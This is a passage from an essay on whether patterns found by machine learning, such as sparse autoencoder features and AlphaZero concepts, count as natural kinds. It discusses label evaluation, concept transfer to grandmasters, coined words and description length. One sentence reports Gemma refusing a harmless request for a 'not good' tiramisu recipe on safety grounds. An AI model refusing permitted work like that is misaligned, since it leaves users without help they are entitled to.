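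Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes rise and fall together but very little about which genes control which. If so, its features resemble the barometer, whose reading helps predict storms but can't be used to cause them. The conclusion is plausible, but the test could have missed a good deal of what the model learned about gene regulation. The database of known targets is far from complete, the sample was only 20 cells, and silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average. The second SAE made it less likely that a lack of varied training cells explains the result, but another method might still find information about regulation that SAEs miss.

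The two tests also examine different things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is a component inside the system, from its content, which is what the component represents. Ablating a feature in Geneformer changes the vehicle. This can show that the model uses the feature to predict the genes for cell division, which would make the feature a model-level unit. But ablation doesn't change any cell, so it can't show that those genes work together in cells.

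Suppose a laboratory error made 50 unrelated genes appear to rise and fall together in the training data. A network could easily learn a feature for these genes, because the feature would help predict them. Ablating it would then disrupt the network's predictions for those genes and hardly any others, so the feature would score as well as one for a real biological process. More or better ablations wouldn't reveal the error.

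Even Kendiukhov's second test is partly about the model, since it measures whether the features respond to silencing as known biology implies. To find out whether 50 genes form a unit in the cell, a biologist could silence the gene that supposedly controls the others and measure the others directly, without using a network. For a proposed subtype of patients, the equivalent is a randomised trial of a treatment that acts on the supposed cause. The diabetes trials came close to this, because the drug that worked best in the insulin-resistant group was rosiglitazone, which makes the body respond better to insulin. That is evidence that insulin resistance helps to cause that group's high blood sugar, though it doesn't show that the group is separate from other people with some insulin resistance.

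## Whether anyone can say what the candidate is

Scientists have seldom accepted a new kind without at least a rough idea of what it was. Schindler found only one exception among 33 Nobel-winning discoveries in physics. But an algorithm can output a pattern without any explanation of what it is, as an SAE does with every feature it learns.

### How features get their labels

A language model, the explainer, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, often alongside some that hardly activate it, and writes a label describing what the strong ones have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the label to predict which passages in a set activate the feature. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the label's score. *DECODE* points out that this is a closed loop, because language models both write and score the labels, and nobody has a list of correct ones.

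Testing a label on the same passages that suggested it is circular. Suppose a feature responds to the word "salt", and its ten strongest passages all happen to come from recipes. The explainer might reasonably label it "cooking instructions", and all ten passages will fit because the label came from them. Including a passage about salt mines in the test would expose the error. Biologists run the same kind of circular test when they test clusters of cells on the genes that defined them.

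### Harder tests for a label

Testing a label on new passages can expose one that rests on an accident of the original examples, but it often misses one that is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, had labelled as web development instructions, but that actually responded to something narrower, the programming language Dart. New passages about Dart would probably fit the old label, and random passages about football or tax would neither fit it nor activate the feature, so the label could do well on both. A near-miss, such as a JavaScript tutorial, would reveal the problem because it fits the label but should not activate the feature.

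A language model can generate near-misses by writing new texts from the label. Texts about web development did not activate the Dart feature. Texts written for another label, "third-person singular verbs", did not activate its feature either, because that feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers picked these two cases to showcase their own labelling method, so the cases illustrate how labels can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

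A label can also fit its own feature well and still not pick it out from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a test for this. Take a feature f and another feature g that is active on many of the same texts. Choose a text t<sup>+</sup> that activates only f and a text t<sup>−</sup> that activates only g, and let J(t) be a scorer's estimate of how likely f is to be active on text t, given f's label. The discrimination score is

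S(f) = share of pairs in which J(t<sup>+</sup>) > J(t<sup>−</sup>)

averaged over several similar features g. A label that is equally true of f and g will score about 0.5, the same as guessing, however well it separates f from random text. McCann has not yet run the test on real features.

Even a label that passed all these tests could describe a poor candidate. One expert who tried DECODE, a tool for diagnosing bad labels, found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both features could have accurate and distinct labels, but the boundary between them is arbitrary.

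### How often labels fail

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested labels for 100 random features from each of their SAEs for eight language models. Two other models wrote labels from one set of articles, and each then tested the other's labels on a different set. The score was the chance that the tester would rate a passage that activated the feature above one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 when the inactive passages were random. They fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when the inactive passages were near-misses, which activated another feature with a similar direction. The labels were informative, but testing them only against random passages would have made them look considerably better than they were.

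Delisle and Tan's labels did worse on the 100 GPT-2 features that seemed most important, those whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. Even with random inactive passages, the labels scored 0.47 when one model wrote them and 0.67 when the other did. Many of these features seem to be fragments that together rebuild one very large component of GPT-2's activity, so there may have been nothing for a label to describe. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training the SAE, both scores rose above 0.7.

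McCann looked at labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features from two language models. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 of them, spread over 18 layers, were labelled "plural nouns". On average, reading a label narrowed the 722 features down to the equivalent of about seven. Some of the sharing may be harmless, since several layers could carry the same information. But according to the researchers' own notes, one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in several languages, so the label covered real differences. The 722 features were not a random sample, and many concerned the grammar of nouns and verbs, so features might share labels less often in a whole dictionary. McCann expects more sharing when machines write the labels.

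Three experts used DECODE to examine an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. They judged between 45% and 51% of the features well explained, and found no pattern in the examples for most of the others. These figures are rough because each expert reached a final verdict by hand on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest, not very accurately. Automatic scores could not replace the experts' judgment. In a reference set of 233 features, a rule based on scores alone classed 58% of the patternless ones as well explained.

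### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also pass on a concept without describing it. Chess teachers often do this by giving pupils a set of puzzles that share an idea. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had shown that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not have.

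AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. Let z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> its activity at the same point in a rejected one. They looked for the direction v that solves

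minimise |v<sub>1</sub>| + |v<sub>2</sub>| + … + |v<sub>d</sub>|, such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t

So v should stand for something that the better plan has more of at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Minimising the sum favours a v with few non-zero entries. A v of all zeros would solve the problem as stated, so the actual computation presumably rules that out.

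They checked the method on concepts people had already named. The inequalities held in 99% of new cases for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, and in 92% for strategic themes. Amplifying the direction for a strategic theme could help AlphaZero's network solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network used that direction.

The new directions then had to pass two filters, the first of which tested whether they could be taught. Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, the early version should have learned more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

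The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and found the main directions in each set. They rebuilt v using the same number of directions from each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number they tried. That removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. A concept that passes is unusual relative to a sample of human games, but a player may still have thought of it.

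Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried up to four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no name or description for any concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

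| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster played the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards, where AlphaZero gained space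 instead of winning back material.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports results for each concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so this mixture of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than about seven times, as the reported figures imply.

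Besides luck, the grandmasters may have improved because studying a dozen surprising moves led them to look for more. The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero used training on random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no control. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think world-class players look for surprising moves anyway, and they call the study a proof of concept. Testing each grandmaster on some concepts left out of the lesson would have helped to settle whether this explained the improvement.

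The study also doesn't establish what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of a concept have in common. They could relate the bishop puzzle's concept to known ones, such as controlling space and recapturing pieces. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned to use something that nobody can yet define. Ramsay achieved more, because he could say that argon was an element made of single atoms.

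### New words for machine concepts

If no existing description fits a machine's concept, people could give it a new name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts in machines. For example, OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron" in 2017. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

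They also taught Google's Gemma model a new word. They added the word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Each training example was a prompt containing the word, with a preferred response and a rejected one.

Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to the model. On the prompts tested, Gemma never wrote enough when asked to "ensure" a response of 400–600 or 600–1000 words, but it often did when a new word replaced "ensure". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer. A new word for diversity greatly increased that chance.

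A third word went in the other direction, and is more relevant to concepts that people lack. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "good" on the best and worst of them. When asked for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, using the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive recipe. When asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused on safety grounds, although the training had not covered negation. Across 50 responses of each type, Gemma gave the "good" ones an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2. The word therefore revealed that Gemma rates refusals badly. But Gemma tends to give 4 out of 5 to almost anything, so it isn't clear that the "good" responses were better than usual.

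*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) takes the idea further by having models answer questionnaires about their new words. Researchers trained one word to produce wrong answers, and the model's replies made clear that the word meant incorrect answers. A model might similarly describe a concept that people could not, and they could test its description like any other label. Here, though, the researchers already knew what the word meant.

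Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that existing words can describe anything, if at length, by saying that short words are easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". That is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't bear on whether they mark natural kinds, since "grue" is short and doesn't mark one. Hewitt and colleagues also say that new words survive only if they apply in many contexts and are still informative, which resembles Goodman's idea of entrenchment. If people used "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" for years to make correct predictions, that would be some evidence that it marks a kind. A newly coined word has no such record, though unlike "dephlogisticated air", it at least doesn't build in a false theory.

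### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

Many features have ordinary descriptions, but researchers don't know which of them matter. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are well suited to this problem and poorly suited to acting on concepts already specified. The disappointing results come from tasks where the concepts were specified in advance. Each of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 questions named a property for the probes to detect. Another benchmark used 500 chosen concepts, and simple methods beat SAEs both at detecting them and at steering a model towards them.

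Results are better on tasks where the concept is the output. To find out what makes people click on headlines, Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. They treated each label as a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods based on keywords and topics, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, researchers found that after a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line. Further interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

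Peng and colleagues explain that mistakes do less harm in this work because researchers can catch them later. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor protest detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis, which people can then test by reading new headlines and counting clicks. The distinction has exceptions, since a 2025 study found that SAEs can steer models well if researchers choose the right features. The 2026 version of the paper, *Position*, no longer says that the distinction "cleanly" separates good results from bad.

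This check works only if people can apply the label without the SAE. The concept is then usually familiar, and the discovery is that it predicts something. Learning that protests attract clicks is useful, but "protest" is not a new kind. A feature for an unfamiliar concept would be harder to check this way, because nobody would know which headlines to count.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to use images to get closer to unfamiliar concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a vision model's activity without labels and checked whether the features matched categories people already had. For everyday scenes, 26% of categories had a feature that tracked them at least moderately well, compared with 8% for principal component analysis and 3% for k-means. The best k-means cluster for "person" responded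 to roads. In pictures of fish, some SAE features picked out heads and dorsal fins.

The test closest to real discovery used *Heliconius* butterflies, some of whose subspecies mimic one another. Beattie and colleagues ranked every feature by how well it separated a pair of look-alike subspecies:

selectivity = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Here p is the chance that a random picture of one subspecies activates the feature more strongly than a random picture of the other. The score runs from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Features for the markings that experts use to tell the subspecies apart ranked near the top.

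All of these were rediscoveries, and Beattie and colleagues leave new discoveries to future work. Rediscovery is a sensible first step, because a method that misses known markings is unlikely to find unknown ones. But it doesn't show how many of the other high-ranking features are spurious. The background in the photographs could also separate two subspecies, and an expert who finds a familiar marking at the top of the list has little reason to check the rest.

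### Kinds that nobody can understand

Requiring an account of what a candidate is could exclude some of the most interesting ones. A machine could find a real kind that is too complicated for any human to understand, just as some birds can see contrasts in plumage that people cannot. A kind can be real without anyone understanding it. Argon was in the air long before anyone could describe it, and none of the main philosophical theories of natural kinds requires that people understand a kind's nature. But people decide whether to accept a candidate on the evidence they have, and they can reasonably withhold acceptance from something that later turns out to be real.

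A natural kind that nobody understands can also look like noise. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on two models of cells. For nearly half of the concepts, neither an immunologist nor an automated comparison with known biological processes found an interpretation. The paper suggests that gaps in biological knowledge may explain some of these cases. That is possible, but the experts who used DECODE also found thousands of features with no visible pattern, and nobody would want to treat them all as discoveries.

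Even without a description, other evidence can help to distinguish a meaningful feature from noise. A researcher can check whether an unlabelled feature is missing from a random network, recurs in new data, predicts measurements that nobody used to find it, and has consistent effects when amplified or suppressed. AlphaZero's teachability filter is another such test, since one network learned from another's examples without anyone saying what the examples had in common. A candidate that passed all of these tests would very probably be more than noise.

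Without an account of what a pattern is, however, researchers would have trouble deciding which controls to run. They check for differences between hospital scanners because they know that patients who seem to form a group may only have been scanned on the same machine. They could not list likely causes in this way for a pattern they did not understand at all, or say in which new circumstances it should hold or break down. They could therefore reasonably rely on the pattern in conditions like those already tested, but would need to be much more careful elsewhere. Rayleigh was in a similar position when he knew only that nitrogen from the air contained something heavy. That was enough to justify looking for a new gas, but not enough for Mendeleev to place the gas in the periodic table.

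## Unification, economy and the choice between rival classifications

Two classifications of the same things can both do well on tests of recurrence, prediction and intervention. The same patients may sort into either three or four fairly stable groups, and feature dictionaries of different sizes may describe the same neural network about equally well. Scientists choosing between such classifications have often preferred the one that explains more with less. Whewell and Mill, whose work on classification began the modern debate about natural kinds, each defended part of this idea.

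### Whewell's consilience and Mill's Kinds

Isaac Newton inferred a force of gravity from the movements of the moon and planets. The same force also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Whewell used the term consilience for cases like this, where an idea explains classes of facts it wasn't devised to explain. In an 1840 passage in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*, he argued that rules from "remote and unconnected quarters" could meet at one point only if that was "the point where truth resides". He also thought that no such theory had ever turned out to be false, but phlogiston theory had unified many facts and was later rejected.

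Whewell held classifications to a similar standard. If botanists sort plants by their flowers and fruit, and then again by their roots and leaves, the results should largely agree. Khalidi explains in *Cognitive Kinds* that Whewell wanted groups to rest on properties that generally occur with other properties. Mill likewise wanted the members of a class to have "the greatest number of properties in common". For what he called a Kind, he also required that the shared properties not all follow from a few of them. White things share only whiteness and whatever follows from it, but chemists could study phosphorus for generations and keep finding properties that nobody could have deduced from the known ones.

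Mill and Whewell disagreed about what puts a thing in a group. For Mill, an "impassable barrier" separates one Kind from another, and a classifier looks for marks that show which side a thing is on. Whewell thought that naturalists build a group around a type, a typical member that the others resemble. *Mill on Kinds and Types* (2009), a blog post, quotes Mill's reply that botanists do not assemble a species of buttercup from all the plants that sufficiently resemble a model buttercup. In *Biological essentialism and the tidal change of natural kinds*, Wilkins thinks that modern philosophers of biology mostly inherited Mill's view, while taxonomists have always worked with types. K-means also works with something like types. It assigns each point to the nearest centre and does not require a barrier between the groups.

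Mill also thought that many properties occur together with no cause behind the connection. John Venn objected that many of these connections are causal, and Khalidi agrees.

### Measuring economy in bits

Neither Whewell nor Mill said how many shared properties would justify a new category. Information theory offers a way to work this out. Suppose someone has to send a table of data to a colleague, who must be able to rebuild it exactly. The sender can first describe some categories and then use them to describe the data more briefly. The description length is the total number of bits:

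L = L(categories) + L(data given categories)

A classification can be used to describe data in two parts. The first part states the categories and which objects belong to each, and the second gives the details that the categories leave open. Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the classification that makes the total length of the two parts smallest. Adding categories usually shortens the second part but lengthens the first.

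Take 1,000 objects in two equal groups, and some yes-or-no properties that each occur in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Half of all the objects have any given property, so without the groups each property costs one bit per object. Anyone who knows the groups can usually guess the answer, which reduces the cost to

H(0.9) = −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

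But the sender also has to state which group each object belongs to, which takes one bit per object, and the percentages, which take few enough bits to ignore. The sender could instead do without groups and use one property to predict the others. Any two properties agree in 82% of the objects, so each property after the first would take H(0.82), or about 0.680 bits per object.

| Properties | Bits without groups | Bits with two groups | Bits with one property as a guide |
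|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,469 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,938 | 1,680 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,876 | 3,040 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,690 | 7,121 |

The groups make the message 469 bits longer with one property but 4,310 bits shorter with ten. A category therefore shortens the message only when it organises several properties. It also has to do better than simpler predictors, which in this example requires four properties. The diabetes subgroups did poorly in a similar comparison, since age alone predicted the rise in blood sugar about as well as all five groups.

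Counting properties can mislead when the properties overlap. If a hospital records weight in kilograms, weight in pounds and trouser size, a "heavy" group will seem to organise three properties when it organises about one. Mill's requirement that the properties not follow from one another guards against this. The number of bits also depends on the language in which the sender describes the categories, which brings back the problem of "grue". More data usually makes the choice of language matter less, but every emerald examined so far fits both "grue" and "green", so these observations cannot favour one over the other.

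Description length has an advantage over the score that Dinga and colleagues examined in their Dutch depression data, because that score cannot be calculated for a single group. A researcher can calculate description length in bits for one group, four groups or a continuous scale of severity, and compare the results directly.

### What a feature costs

SAEs already trade accuracy against economy, but they usually measure economy by sparsity, the number of features active at once. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead. They treat an SAE as a way of sending a network's activations to someone else. If L<sub>0</sub> features are active for a given word, out of D in the dictionary, and stating how strongly each is active takes B bits, the cost is at most about

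L<sub>0</sub> (B + log<sub>2</sub> D)

The term log<sub>2</sub> D is the number of bits needed to pick one feature out of the dictionary. With a larger dictionary, an SAE can use fewer features at a time, but each one takes more bits to identify.

Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. With seven bits for the strength of each active feature, it needs 1,405 bits per word, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 words, so that only one was ever active. They calculate that this would need 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits, though it loses about 7% of the variation in the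 activations and the other two lose none. The formula also doesn't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, which in the extreme case would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Small dictionaries had features for tiny fragments of digits, while very large ones had features that looked like whole digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes. This result is encouraging because people write digits by making strokes, but it comes from one simple dataset.

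Dictionary size also affects how finely an SAE divides things. A broad feature in a small dictionary can become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Some splits are useful, but dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts probably aren't.

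Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simple model to show when a separate feature for a combination of concepts shortens the description. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can learn one feature for each, or it can split them into three: A without B, B without A, and both together. The split always improves sparsity, because fewer features are active on average, but it only sometimes shortens the description. If A and B are unrelated, they coincide in 1% of inputs, and sending the features takes 0.938 bits per input without the split and 0.954 with it. If they coincide in 8% of inputs, the split reduces the total from 0.938 bits to 0.685. A combined category therefore shortens the description when its parts occur together much more often than chance, which is also what makes something a property cluster.

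Absorption is a different problem, in which a general feature fails to activate on specific cases because other features have taken over its role there. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the term this way and credits it to David Chanin and colleagues. The feature that responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state" looks like an example. Sparsity probably explains this. If a "beagle" feature also supplies the direction for "dog", the "dog" feature can stay off, and the SAE uses one feature instead of two. The "dog" feature then covers only dogs other than beagles, and a researcher who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat beagles as dogs.

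### Whether there is a right dictionary

Splitting and absorption might only mean that researchers haven't yet found the right dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

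To test completeness, they added features one at a time from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one. A feature with no close match in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing something. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Features that did have a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE counted the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in another half its size.

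To test whether SAE features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that begin with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

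Leask and colleagues attribute the problem to the sparsity penalty and illustrate it with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would be enough, with two active for each object, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", only one would be active for each object. If all nine combinations are equally common, identifying one takes about 3.17 bits with either dictionary. The larger dictionary therefore doesn't shorten the description of the data, and it has three more entries to define. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it would need 10,000 entries instead of 200.

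The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence about atomicity. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, and an SAE will return some breakdown of any input. Training it on random directions for comparison would show how much of the result reflects real structure. The atomic theory of features also allows for a canonical dictionary that SAEs find only with the right settings, so these results count more against commonly trained SAEs than against the theory.

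A natural kind can be made of simpler parts, as water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. If "Einstein" breaks down into more basic directions, that may rule it out as a basic unit of the model, but it doesn't affect whether a category in the world is a natural kind.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Zhang and Wang instead set a standard for the whole dictionary, which they call an atomic interpretable unit basis. Features and concepts should match one to one, and the dictionary should cover all the concepts. Every feature should activate on some input, but only a few should activate on any given input.

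Researchers tested more than 600 SAEs and paid particular attention to dominant features, which account for the largest share of the activity. A language model read a description of each feature and ranked three passages by how strongly it expected each to activate the feature. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The difference between the two groups is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't clearly show it, but it concerns the features that researchers rely on most. Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates.

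Units can be hard to count, as with one pair of near-duplicate features in an SAE for the model Pythia 160M. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they were rarely active together. Yet when Zhang and Wang pushed the network along either feature's direction, the same next word became more likely, by a similar amount. They call this sharding. The features are two units if judged by what activates them, but look more like one if judged by their effects. The proposed standard doesn't settle such cases, because someone first has to decide what the concepts are and how finely to divide them.

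### Ranking explanations by their virtues

Economy is one of several reasons to prefer an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such reasons, which they call explanatory virtues, from philosophers of science and apply them to explanations of neural networks. They argue that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

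| Virtue | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the data already collected | Probability of the data, given the explanation |
| Descriptiveness | Fits each observation taken separately | Sum of the log probabilities of the single observations |
| Co-explanation | Explains why observations go together | Log accuracy minus descriptiveness |
| Precision, power and unification | Makes definite predictions, about single observations and about combinations | Expected values of the log accuracy, descriptiveness and co-explanation |
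| Prior | Fits background knowledge | Probability of the explanation before seeing the data |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction | Yes or no |
| Simplicity | Uses few entities, few bits or a short program | A count of any of these |
| Fruitfulness | Fits new data | Probability of the new data, given the explanation |
| Falsifiability | Makes claims that a test could refute | Yes or no |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse with any small change | A local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity |
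| Lawfulness | Draws on general laws | A judgement |

Several of these virtues are versions of ideas from Whewell and Mill. In the example with 1,000 objects, when an object has all ten properties typical of its group, the two-group explanation gives that combination a probability of about 0.174, whereas multiplying the ten separate probabilities of one half gives about 0.001. Co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, about 7.5 bits. With only one property it would be zero. The measure for being hard to vary, log accuracy minus complexity, is also familiar, because it is the description length with its sign reversed if complexity is counted in bits.

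Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They also require any explanation of a network to be falsifiable and to trace causes step by step. A record of every calculation in a network meets these requirements and is perfectly accurate, but it's a poor explanation because it simplifies nothing and predicts nothing new. A clustering of a network's inputs can be simple and testable, but it doesn't trace causes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give fairly accurate explanations and use one dictionary of features for many inputs. But researchers can keep adding features with little justification, and some features hardly affect the network's output, so these explanations may be too easy to vary. Circuits, which trace how particular components produce a result, explain causes better but usually cover one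 task at a time.

Compact proofs, the method they find most promising, turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for large models.

The list of virtues should help with cases like one from 2023 and 2024, when two research teams gave incompatible explanations of how a network learned the same algebraic task. But it provides no way to weigh one virtue against another. If one explanation is simpler and the other unifies more, Ayonrinde and Jaburi can only advise researchers to look for the best available trade-offs and choose among them according to their purposes.

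### One classification or several

Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same measurements. A monist holds that there is one correct classification of any set of things, so at most one of two conflicting classifications can be right. The periodic table is the best argument for this. Jewellers, dentists and chemists want different things from gold, yet they all find it useful to treat it as one substance. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall proposes counting as natural only the kinds that inquirers with many different aims and abilities would all recognise. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, doubts that any kind would pass this test if it included every possible aim, and points out that Franklin-Hall gives no concrete example.

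In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend something like monism for neural networks. They argue that each network has a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how its learned structures produce its behaviour. Their case has some force, because a network carries out a definite computation and researchers can observe every step, so an explanation that gives the right answers by the wrong steps is wrong. But two different descriptions can agree about every step. Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, for example, works in exactly the same way whether one describes its hidden layer with the original axes or rotated ones.

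Pluralists think several classifications of the same things can all be real. The pluralist John Dupré argues that nature contains many divisions and that people with different interests pick out different ones. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks group them by flavour. Even atoms allow more than one classification. A chemist groups carbon-14 with ordinary carbon because they react in almost the same way, but a nuclear physicist can group it with tritium, a form of hydrogen, because both decay by emitting an electron.

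Khalidi defends a more restrained pluralism, in which each classification has to match real causes. Lithium steadies people's moods through one set of causes in the brain, and colour vision depends on another, so studying them may require different categories. Human interests determine which causes a scientist studies, but they don't create those causes.

Description length gives pluralists a further argument. Suppose 1,000 objects have twenty properties. Ten follow one division into halves, with the same 90% and 10% as before, and the other ten follow a second, unrelated division. Describing the data takes 20,000 bits without groups, 15,690 with one division and 11,380 with both. A single classification with four groups would also take 11,380 bits, but it would need 80 percentages to describe the groups, while the two divisions need only 40. Two overlapping classifications are therefore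 the most economical description. K-means could not produce this description because it returns only one division at a time.

### Classification for a purpose

A more radical view is that nobody can say which classification is correct without saying what it is for. Hennig (2018) argues this for cluster analysis in *What are the true clusters?* He distinguishes realist aims, such as finding species, from constructive ones, such as dividing customers into market segments. A shop that wants five catalogues can reasonably divide its customers into five groups even if the customers form a continuum.

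Hennig thinks realist aims also require choices. People fall into real categories such as male and female, but these needn't form separate clusters in the results of an attitude survey. Some species live over huge areas, so an algorithm such as k-means, which penalises large distances within a group, could wrongly split them. Researchers therefore have to say what sort of group they are looking for before they judge whether a method has found it. In Hennig's view, researchers make clustering scientific by being open about these choices rather than by reaching a unique answer. He still believes classification has to be constrained by a reality outside anyone's control.

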